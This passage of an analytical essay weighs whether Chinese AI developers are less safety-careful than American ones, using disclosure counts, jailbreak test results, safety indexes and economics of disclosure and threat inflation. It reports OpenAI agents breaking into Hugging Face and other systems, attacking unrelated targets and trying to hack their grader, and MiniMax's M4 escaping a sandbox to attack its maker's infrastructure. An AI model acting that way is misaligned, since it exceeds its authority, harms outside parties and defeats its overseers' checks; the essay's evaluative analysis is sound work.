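One way to test these arguments is to reverse them. Few Americans would accept a paper from a Chinese company arguing that China needed a lead of 12 to 24 months and that safety talks would go best once the United States had fallen far behind. Yet such a paper could cite OpenAI's break-in, the similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and Trump's resistance to guardrails as evidence that Americans were careless.

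They could make the serious reply that American leaders have to face voters, courts and a free press, while China's do not. This argument about values and power may justify wanting a democracy to lead, and it gives some reason to expect that Americans will find out about a careless company. But an escaped AI would be just as destructive if a company in California had built it. Someone who would not accept OpenAI's break-in as a reason for China to hurry should not accept DeepSeek's test results alone as a reason for the United States to hurry.

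The Chinese argument could also be made against China. China is behind in AI models and would benefit if the United States slowed down, so an American official could describe Xi's calls for cooperation on safety as a bid to catch up. Chinese officials would object, correctly, that a country can benefit from a proposal and still mean it, but the same reasoning applies to Amodei and his proposal.

### What the November meeting produced

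At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. By November 11, Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

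On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They discussed AI safety despite the restrictions, which is some evidence against the fear that chip controls make such talks impossible.

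Trump told NBC afterward that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

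The most specific result concerned military AI. On November 20, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work.

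The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. China may accept Bessent's description, but its published account commits it to less. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne reports any agreement on testing models before release, a subject Bessent had expected the governments to discuss.

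Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview, he called for American companies to stay ahead of dangerous Chinese models, so he evidently thought the United States could cooperate with a rival it considered unsafe. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

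## Are the rivals in fact less careful?

Most Chinese developers publish less about safety than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their models have usually been easier to misuse. But the evidence does not show that American companies are consistently careful and Chinese ones consistently careless. Two American developers, Meta and xAI, have scored about as low as the Chinese companies in a well-known ranking, and the most serious publicly known accident happened at OpenAI. Several Chinese developers also became more cautious in the second half of 2026.

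The answer depends partly on whether "careful" refers to what a company publishes, how its models respond to dangerous requests, what its staff do before a release, or how often something goes wrong. A company might test thoroughly without publishing anything, or release a long report on a model that anyone can trick.

### Three figures from Anthropic's paper

In its May 2026 paper on China, Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about AI risks, but cites three figures to argue that their concern has not produced safety practices "on par with labs in the US".

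Anthropic writes in its paper that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It does not say who made this count, which companies were included or how much a company had to publish to qualify, so a single table of refusal rates might count the same as a long system card. The paper also has no matching count for American companies. The sample is small enough that one more publisher would have raised the share from 23% to 31%. Anthropic also writes that none of the 13 had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. This claim is probably more important, because those tests concern some of the worst harms a model could help cause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had published some CBRN results by then.

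The figures for DeepSeek's R1-0528 are easier to trace. The model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the figures on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so Anthropic did not pick the worst result it could find.

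The announcement gives a single number for the American models, which could hide large differences between them. It reports only one jailbreaking technique, and another might have produced a different gap. The result was more than seven months old when Anthropic cited it, and DeepSeek had released at least one newer model by then.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean that DeepSeek's agents failed 12% of the time and the American ones 1%, or 96% and 8%.

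President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its report as proof that "American AI dominates". Neither the choice of subject nor the presentation was neutral, which is a reason to look at other tests. Most of those tests, including some by a Chinese organization, also find that the best American models are harder to misuse.

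For a newer model, Anthropic cites an independent assessment published in April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic does not name the assessors in the paper, give the rates or identify the American models. The American models might have refused 99% of the requests and Kimi 60%, or the American models might have refused 60% and Kimi 20%. Either result would fit Anthropic's description, but in the second case the American models' results would be alarming too.

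Refusal rates also do not measure how much a model's answers would help someone who wanted to cause harm. A model that refused every chemistry question would get a perfect score but be no help to a student.

Together, the three figures are good evidence that a DeepSeek model and a Moonshot model had weak protections and that few Chinese companies had published test results, but poor evidence about how Alibaba's, Tencent's or MiniMax's models behave.

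### What developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, later did a much larger count, covering 857 models that nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the main results. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 models, although the companies may have run tests privately.

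These numbers are very low, but the 3.6% partly reflects the decision to count releases instead of companies or flagship models. A company that publishes a full report on its most powerful model and releases 19 smaller versions without one has documented only 5% of its releases, but perhaps most of the risk. The period also begins in 2021, when such reports were rare everywhere, so the average would be low even if every recent flagship had one. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, and the same method might produce a low figure for some American companies, which have also released many small models.

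The 1.1% figure is the better guide to how careful companies were before release, because a result published months later does not show that anyone ran the test before launch. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by" a safety report. This wording makes the Chinese companies look better than they were, because 22 of the 31 results came out after launch.

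Tencent, the company behind the WeChat messaging app, has since published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. The card includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, and Thorbecke describes Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to publish any. But the card was late by SemiAnalysis's stricter measure. Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 for anyone to download on August 28. When it announced the finished model on November 4, Tencent (2026) promised the weights and system card "in the coming days". By then, people had been able to use the preview for more than two months.

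Chinese companies also make fewer public promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers signed voluntary safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier company to sign. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 30 AI agents. Only one of the five from companies incorporated in China had a documented safety framework, though the index notes that the others may have frameworks they don't document publicly. Ten of the 30 agents had no documented framework, and at most four of those could be Chinese, so at least six came from elsewhere.

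Published test results are a weaker guide to how much testing companies do in China than elsewhere. Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering many AI services to the Chinese public, and they do not normally publish the results. Much of this testing concerns political content, however, so it provides little reassurance about risks from weapons or loss of control.

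American companies publish more, but not always on time. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 more than a month before it published a model card. All three releases would have failed the test of having results at launch.

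American developers also differ in how much they promise to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their commitments to share the results of safety evaluations. Anthropic received 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each, and Google DeepMind 43%, while the lowest score was 0%. Ranking companies by what they actually disclose may give a different order, because some disclose more than they promise. Google DeepMind lost points because its framework does not commit it to publishing results, but it has published model cards. OpenAI does not commit to alerting anyone if a model reaches the Critical level, but in September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached it.

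Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to *Second key update*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of an update to the International AI Safety Report. The summary also reports that companies have implemented the frameworks unevenly and that outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify.

Some of the American lead in publication may come from legal pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It adds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A company that publishes because the law requires it may still be careful, but the publication is weaker evidence that it is.

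### How models respond to misuse

Several groups have tested DeepSeek's models, with very different results. In early 2025 the American technology company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from a standard set of harmful requests. SecurityWeek reported that every attempt succeeded against DeepSeek's R1, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1. The rate for the other models ranged from 36% to 96%. How much worse R1 looks therefore depends on which model a speaker compares it with. It did far worse than o1, but the weakest of the other models resisted only two of the 50 prompts.

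Later in 2025, Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risks, tested a newer DeepSeek model alongside American and Chinese competitors. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the results. The table shows how often each model withstood a jailbreak in the three tests.

| Tester | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's resistance | Resistance of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, early 2025 | R1 | 0% | o1, 74%; others, 4–64% |
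| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | 6% | American reference models, 92% |
| Holistic AI, late 2025 | V3.2 Exp | 87% | Claude 4.5 and MiniMax M2, 100%; GPT-4.5, 97%; other Chinese models, 32–84% |

DeepSeek may have greatly improved its protections, or Holistic AI may have used weaker attacks than CAISI. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right, because the testers used different requests and techniques. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable.

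In Holistic AI's test, the two American models resisted an average of 98.5% of jailbreaks and the five Chinese models 69%. But MiniMax M2 did as well as Claude, and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family were 52 percentage points apart. So a model's nationality, or even its developer, did not reliably predict its behavior. The comparison also included no models from xAI or Meta, so the American average describes only OpenAI and Anthropic.

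The gap between two models also depends on how they are tested. On ordinary harmful requests, Kimi K2 gave a safe response 81% of the time and DeepSeek's model 94%. That 13-point gap grew to 45 points under jailbreaking. Someone choosing a model for a school might care most about the first comparison, while someone worried about determined criminals would learn more from the second.

Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, tests models from 15 leading developers in China and elsewhere. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of its results for the third quarter of 2025, reports that only 40% of models scored above 80 on one measure of safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in every test. This supports Anthropic's claim that its own models and OpenAI's are harder to misuse than Chinese ones. But the result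 separates Anthropic and OpenAI from all the other developers tested, including another American company, Google, whose models did not stay above 80.

Most models did worse on honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early sign of whether people could lose control of an AI system. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Jailbreak figures from 2025 may therefore make today's models look worse than they are, but progress against jailbreaks does not show that developers have become better at controlling their models.

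Newer Chinese models can still have weak protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in capability but far behind them in safety. Weak protections matter more in a model this capable than in the DeepSeek models of 2025, because it can give a criminal more help.

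Even a good refusal score gives limited protection when a model has open weights. This applies equally to American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four in CAISI's test.

Chinese government bodies test Chinese models too, but the public learns little from the results. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results are anonymous. Outsiders therefore often can't tell which companies need to improve.

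In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a new safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These are real problems for users, but a model could do well on both and still help someone make a weapon.

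### What developers do before a release

Less is known about what a company's staff do before a release, and much of the evidence comes from the company itself. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that it described as competitive with the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests before the release. If it ran none, that was a failure of internal practice, which is more serious than a failure to publish.

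A year later, DeepSeek was behaving differently. It commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, according to Thorbecke, who does not report the findings. In early December 2026 it published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes the policy.

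Other Chinese developers announced precautions at about the same time. The table draws on Thorbecke and Ma and, for Tencent's training data, on Chang (2026), *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*.

| Developer | Model | Reported precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | Limited the cybersecurity material in its training data |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced its cybersecurity capabilities |
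| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed its security, then released the weights in stages |
| MiniMax | M4 | Restricted some capabilities to selected Chinese research institutions |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship | Added guardrails and kept a more powerful version closed |

Some of these measures should work better than others for models with open weights. If Tencent leaves dangerous material out of the training data, a user who removes the model's refusals still has a model with less knowledge of that material. The user could train it on what was left out, but that takes data and skill. Guardrails added after training are usually easier to remove.

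Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to notice misuse while it can still withdraw access. How much this helps depends on whether the developer is willing to change its plans. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers and promised to release the full weights by November 4, as Willison noted at the time. Because Moonshot set the date in advance, it looks more like the company was following a schedule than waiting to decide based on what it learned.

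Companies may also restrict their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba can charge for a closed model more easily than for one that anyone can download, and Anthropic's paper mentions investors' concerns about how Chinese companies make money from open weights. The restriction may reduce risk whatever the motive, but it is less likely to last if the company's commercial interests change.

Z.ai had started earlier than most of the others. In August 2026 the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited it with two of the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer, made within little more than a month. The company therefore had both poor test results, for its model GLM-5.2, and some of the most promising changes in practice. An assessment would have needed both the test and the company's announcements to identify the weak protections and the changes.

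The Chinese government's position has also shifted. In September 2026 it released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI. Thorbecke writes that officials have also announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle. The framework makes it harder to argue that Beijing ignores the risk of losing control, but it does not show that companies test for it. At least some Chinese researchers have begun to do so. A Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found that some basic building blocks of a loss of control were already present and measurable.

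American companies' internal practice has weaknesses too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records a case in which outside testers finished only after a model was in broad use inside the company. A model that might escape control can do so during this internal use, before the public has access to it. The institute also found that OpenAI had the final say over which of the outside testers' findings appeared in its system cards. An outside evaluation in an OpenAI system card is therefore less independent than it may look, and the same could be true of Tencent's or DeepSeek's commissioned assessment.

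Still, leading American developers were using outside testers well before Tencent published its card. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. On current evidence, this kind of testing is more established at Anthropic and OpenAI than at any Chinese company. But employees at both companies reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, so having a testing program does not mean the tests are good enough.

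### When things go wrong

OpenAI had ranked second for safety before its agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems in the best-known AI accident of 2026. In August, METR published an investigation of the break-in.

Amodei, who cites METR's investigation, describes the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked, they attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

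Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor and uses the incident to argue for his own plan to slow down. But he does not use it to claim that Anthropic is safe, and he cites Anthropic's own investigation of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. This admission makes his account more credible, but it also means that Anthropic's precautions sometimes failed.

MiniMax has reported that, during tests and training, M4 showed it could combine software flaws to break out of a sealed environment, gain greater control of outside computers and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defenses in response. Ma's account does not make clear whether MiniMax had asked the model to attempt these attacks, so they may have been a successful test of a dangerous ability rather than an accident.

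American companies have the worse record on known outcomes. This is weak evidence that they are less careful, because they also have more capable agents. A model too weak to find a way out of a sealed test environment will not escape, even if its developer takes hardly any precautions.

Companies also differ in how well they detect and report incidents. Suppose agents escape ten times at each of two companies. One company detects eight escapes, the other detects two, and both publish all they detect. The public record would then make the less watchful company look four times as safe. An incident count is more useful if outsiders know how many agents each company runs and how closely it monitors them.

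The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence against the claim that American companies have the problem under control. OpenAI had a detailed safety framework, a team of safety researchers and regular system cards, and its agents still attacked other companies. A Chinese developer without these things might do even worse with equally capable agents. But the evidence does not show how much worse, and someone would need to know that to judge whether going faster was worth the risk.

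### How rankings change with the measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), the best-known attempt to combine these measures, graded eight companies. The table gives the overall scores, on a scale where an A is worth about 4, and some of the grades behind them.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
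| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | C+ | A- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C- | C+ | B |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C | C+ | C |
| xAI | 1.17 | F | D+ | C |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | D | D- | C- |
| Meta | 1.10 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D+ | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | D+ | F | D+ |

The five American companies scored higher on average than the three Chinese companies, 1.87 to 1.04. But the large gap is the 0.91 points between Google DeepMind and xAI. Only 0.19 points separate xAI, in fourth place, from Alibaba Cloud, in last.

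Below the top three, the order depends on the measure. Meta did better than all three Chinese companies on safety frameworks but worse than all of them on information sharing. Every Chinese company did better than xAI on current harms. Even among the top three, OpenAI was ahead of Google DeepMind on information sharing but behind it on current harms. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI systems far more capable than today's.

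The index relies heavily on what companies disclose. Ten of its 35 indicators concern information sharing, and four more concern published safety frameworks. It would therefore underrate a careful but secretive company, and might overrate one with good documents and poor habits. OpenAI ranked second and the Hugging Face incident still happened, although a single accident cannot show that the ranking was wrong.

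Some rankings changed in the next edition, in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic again came first, with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments, and it called on Anthropic to reverse a change made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

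An American official who compares Anthropic with DeepSeek can use this index to argue that China is less careful. A Chinese official could compare xAI with Z.ai in the December edition and find almost no difference, or look only at current harms and find Z.ai ahead.

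## How much should a claim count when the speaker gains from it?

Almost everyone who compares AI developers' safety practices has a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek for customers, Bessent speaks for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, and the Chinese state owns Global Times. A listener who dismissed all such speakers would miss some true warnings, but believing them all is impossible because some of their claims contradict each other. The listener can use probability theory to decide how much weight to give each claim.

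### Weighing an accusation

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is less careful than its accuser. Out of 200 such rivals, 100 would be less careful. The accuser gains from making the charge, and would make it against 90 of those 100 and 70 of the others. Then 90 of the 160 accusations would be true, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief from 50% to only about 56%.

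An independent tester might report carelessness in 90 of the careless rivals and 10 of the others. Since 90 of those 100 reports are true, a report from the tester should raise the belief that a rival is careless to 90%. The accuser notices carelessness as well as the tester does but raises seven times as many false alarms.

These rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. A listener can still roughly estimate them from a speaker's record, for example by checking whether the speaker has ever called a competitor careful.

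A motive to exaggerate makes an accusation weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the accusation false. If a speaker would accuse every rival regardless of the facts, a listener who was 50% sure the accusation was true should remain 50% sure after hearing it. So the incentive that Zarkesh sees for Anthropic to distrust OpenAI is not evidence that OpenAI is careful.

Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. The accuser in the example would clear 10 of the careless rivals and 30 of the others, so a listener who hears it clear a rival should lower their belief that the rival is careless from 50% to 25%. For the same reason, Amodei's admission that Anthropic had incidents resembling OpenAI's break-in is more persuasive than his criticism of Chinese developers.

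Repeating an accusation adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten accusers with these rates reached their opinions independently, together they would raise the listener's belief to about 93%. But if all ten were repeating the CAISI result on DeepSeek, the listener would have evidence from only one test.

An accuser can also mislead by choosing among true facts. Suppose five groups independently test a rival's models, and each test has a 90% chance of making a careless rival look bad and a 20% chance of making a careful one look bad. A listener who starts out 50% sure that the rival is careless should become 82% sure after hearing one bad result from a test chosen at random. If the accuser instead searches all five tests and cites only a bad one, the listener should become only about 60% sure, because even a careful rival will have at least one bad result 67% of the time.

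Testers can have interests of their own. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics of product ratings, Dranove and Jin (2010) note that companies issuing bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which may make the agencies generous. An AI evaluator that relies on developers for fees or access could face the same temptation. An evaluator working for a government that wants to show its own country's models are better could be tempted to judge foreign models harshly.

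### When a rival publishes nothing

People often treat a company's silence about safety as an admission. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains when this is reasonable, using the example of a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague about the number but cannot lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by disclosing the exact number.

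Milgrom (1981) gets the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that he withholds only very unfavorable information. In the process economists call unraveling, the best company discloses its quality to stand out, the second best then has the same reason to do so, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing.

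If this held for AI, people could presume that any developer that published no safety results had bad ones. But the argument works only if disclosures are truthful, easy to check and free of cost. The company must also know its own quality, and buyers must know that it does. In Milgrom's model, buyers can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

AI developers often fail to meet these conditions. A company may have nothing to disclose because it never ran the tests. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarizes a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed that when some sellers don't know their own quality, bad sellers can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

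Disclosure also takes staff time, and details of a biological weapons test might help an attacker. Dranove and Jin explain that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, so the silent ones include average sellers as well as the worst. Some customers don't look for the information, or care more about price. A whole industry may also prefer silence. Cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harms, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes.

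How much readers can infer from a developer's silence therefore depends on how often careful and careless developers each publish. The table assumes a 50% prior probability that a developer is careless.

| Situation | Careful developers that publish | Careless developers that publish | Chance a silent developer is careless | Chance a publishing developer is careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone publishes | 10% | 1% | 52% | 9% |
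| Most careful developers publish | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| The law makes nearly everyone publish | 99% | 90% | 91% | 48% |

In the first case, 99 of 100 careless developers are silent, but so are 90 of 100 careful ones, so silence is almost no evidence of carelessness, while publishing is strong evidence of care. Chinese releases between 2021 and September 2026 were closer to the first case than the second, since SemiAnalysis found that only 1.1% had a published safety result by launch. If more Chinese companies follow Tencent and publish system cards, continued silence from the rest will be stronger evidence of carelessness.

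When the law requires companies to disclose safety findings, a company that fails to disclose looks bad, but one that complies shows little about how careful it is. Such a rule can also discourage testing. A drug company that had to disclose every study of side effects might run fewer studies, and an AI developer that had to publish every worrying result might avoid looking for problems.

People do not always treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback on AI developers, so it may trust some silent companies too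 much even as politicians condemn others too quickly.

### Why errors may lean toward alarm

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays prompted by the Iraq War, describes it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". The editors acknowledge that several contributors find this definition imperfect. One difficulty is that people disagree about what a disinterested analysis would conclude.

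Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses the term more narrowly, for knowing exaggeration, and calls it "threat emphasis" when people who sincerely believe the danger is massive appeal to fear. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, worried about falling support for the Iraq War, told his staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat", but the memo alone does not show whether he thought he was exaggerating. A sincere claim can still be inaccurate, and a listener usually can't tell whether the speaker is sincere.

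Alarming claims can spread more easily when the evidence is secret, because nobody can disprove them. In the summer of 2026, the White House flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models and imposed export controls that took two of them offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic disputed how serious the vulnerability was. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, relays the company's complaint that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The government may have had good reason to keep it secret, but outsiders had to decide which of two interested parties to believe.

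When evidence is thin, people tend to assume the worst about rivals. Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers tend to overestimate how hostile other states are and how centralized and coordinated their behavior is. Someone who makes the second mistake about AI might treat one DeepSeek model's weak refusals as a policy of the whole Chinese industry. Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, trace exaggerated threats to a "negativity bias", in which bad news influences judgment more than good news.

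*Quick on the Draw* found a similar imbalance in an experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Participants saw the mobilization of even a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of a large part as conciliatory. If AI companies judge each other this way, a competitor's accident will damage trust more than a gesture such as OpenAI's publication of its perplexity losses can repair it.

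Worst-case planning is a more defensible source of false alarms. Suppose that ignoring a careless rival would do nine times as much harm as taking precautions against a careful one. An official should then take precautions whenever the chance of carelessness is above 10%. But if the official also announces at that threshold that the rival is careless, the announcement will be wrong up to nine times in ten. The precaution may be sensible, but the public will have a false idea of the evidence. And if the precaution is to build AI faster, it adds its own danger, so a false alarm may do more than a ninth of the harm of ignoring a careless rival.

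Officials also expect more blame for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it. Rosenberg writes that underestimating a threat can hurt a politician far more, but gives a counterexample. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked his opponent, Mitt Romney, for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States. Romney suffered politically for apparently overestimating Russia, largely because he seemed to be underestimating terrorism.

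People can also gain from raising alarm. An agency set up to deal with a threat needs it to look serious enough to justify its budget, and few people have as strong a reason to argue that the threat is small. A threat can also help politicians pass laws on other subjects. After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration won money for schools and universities with a bill it named the National Defense Education Act.

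Some American politicians similarly cite China to argue against AI rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz may be right that such rules would slow American companies, but someone who opposed them for other reasons would also have reason to bring up China.

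Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, policymakers in Washington adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first to build it would gain lasting dominance. Together these ideas make responding to any rival's progress look urgent, though none of them is about how careful the rival is.

Governments underestimate threats too. In the 1960s American analysts underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, and people who doubted that it was violating the biological weapons treaty were wrong. A warning that works can also look exaggerated afterward, because the precautions it prompted prevented the danger. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, and an overconfident official can just as easily be too sure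 that a rival is harmless as too sure that it is dangerous.

In AI policy, some speakers gain from downplaying a danger. A company that wants to sell chips to China benefits if people think Chinese models are safe, and a developer that wants lighter regulation benefits if people think its own models are safe. Listeners should therefore check whether a speaker gains from exaggerating a danger or from downplaying it before assuming that the speaker is exaggerating.

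### Does race talk change minds?

The most relevant experiment on American opinion had mixed results. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, researchers told all participants that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short news articles. One called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking appealing to the common good of humanity.

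Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The article urging Americans to stay ahead had little effect on either answer. The article quoting Musk reduced support for more military investment by 27%, but the one quoting Hawking had little effect. The difference may come from the wording, the speaker or chance.

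This experiment is only indirect evidence about the rival-safety argument. Its questions concerned military AI, not safety rules, and none of the articles claimed that China was less careful. It also does not measure how persuasive talk of a race is in general, because even the people who read no article had heard that a race was beginning.

Polls suggest that many Americans want the United States to lead in AI and also want stricter rules. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in March 2025 a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep the American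 lead and slow China's AI development.

A poll's sponsor can also gain from its result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that lobbies for responsible AI use. The survey's result is plausible because Change Research found something similar, but the campaign had more reason to publicize it than a less favorable one.

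### Do American warnings protect American companies?

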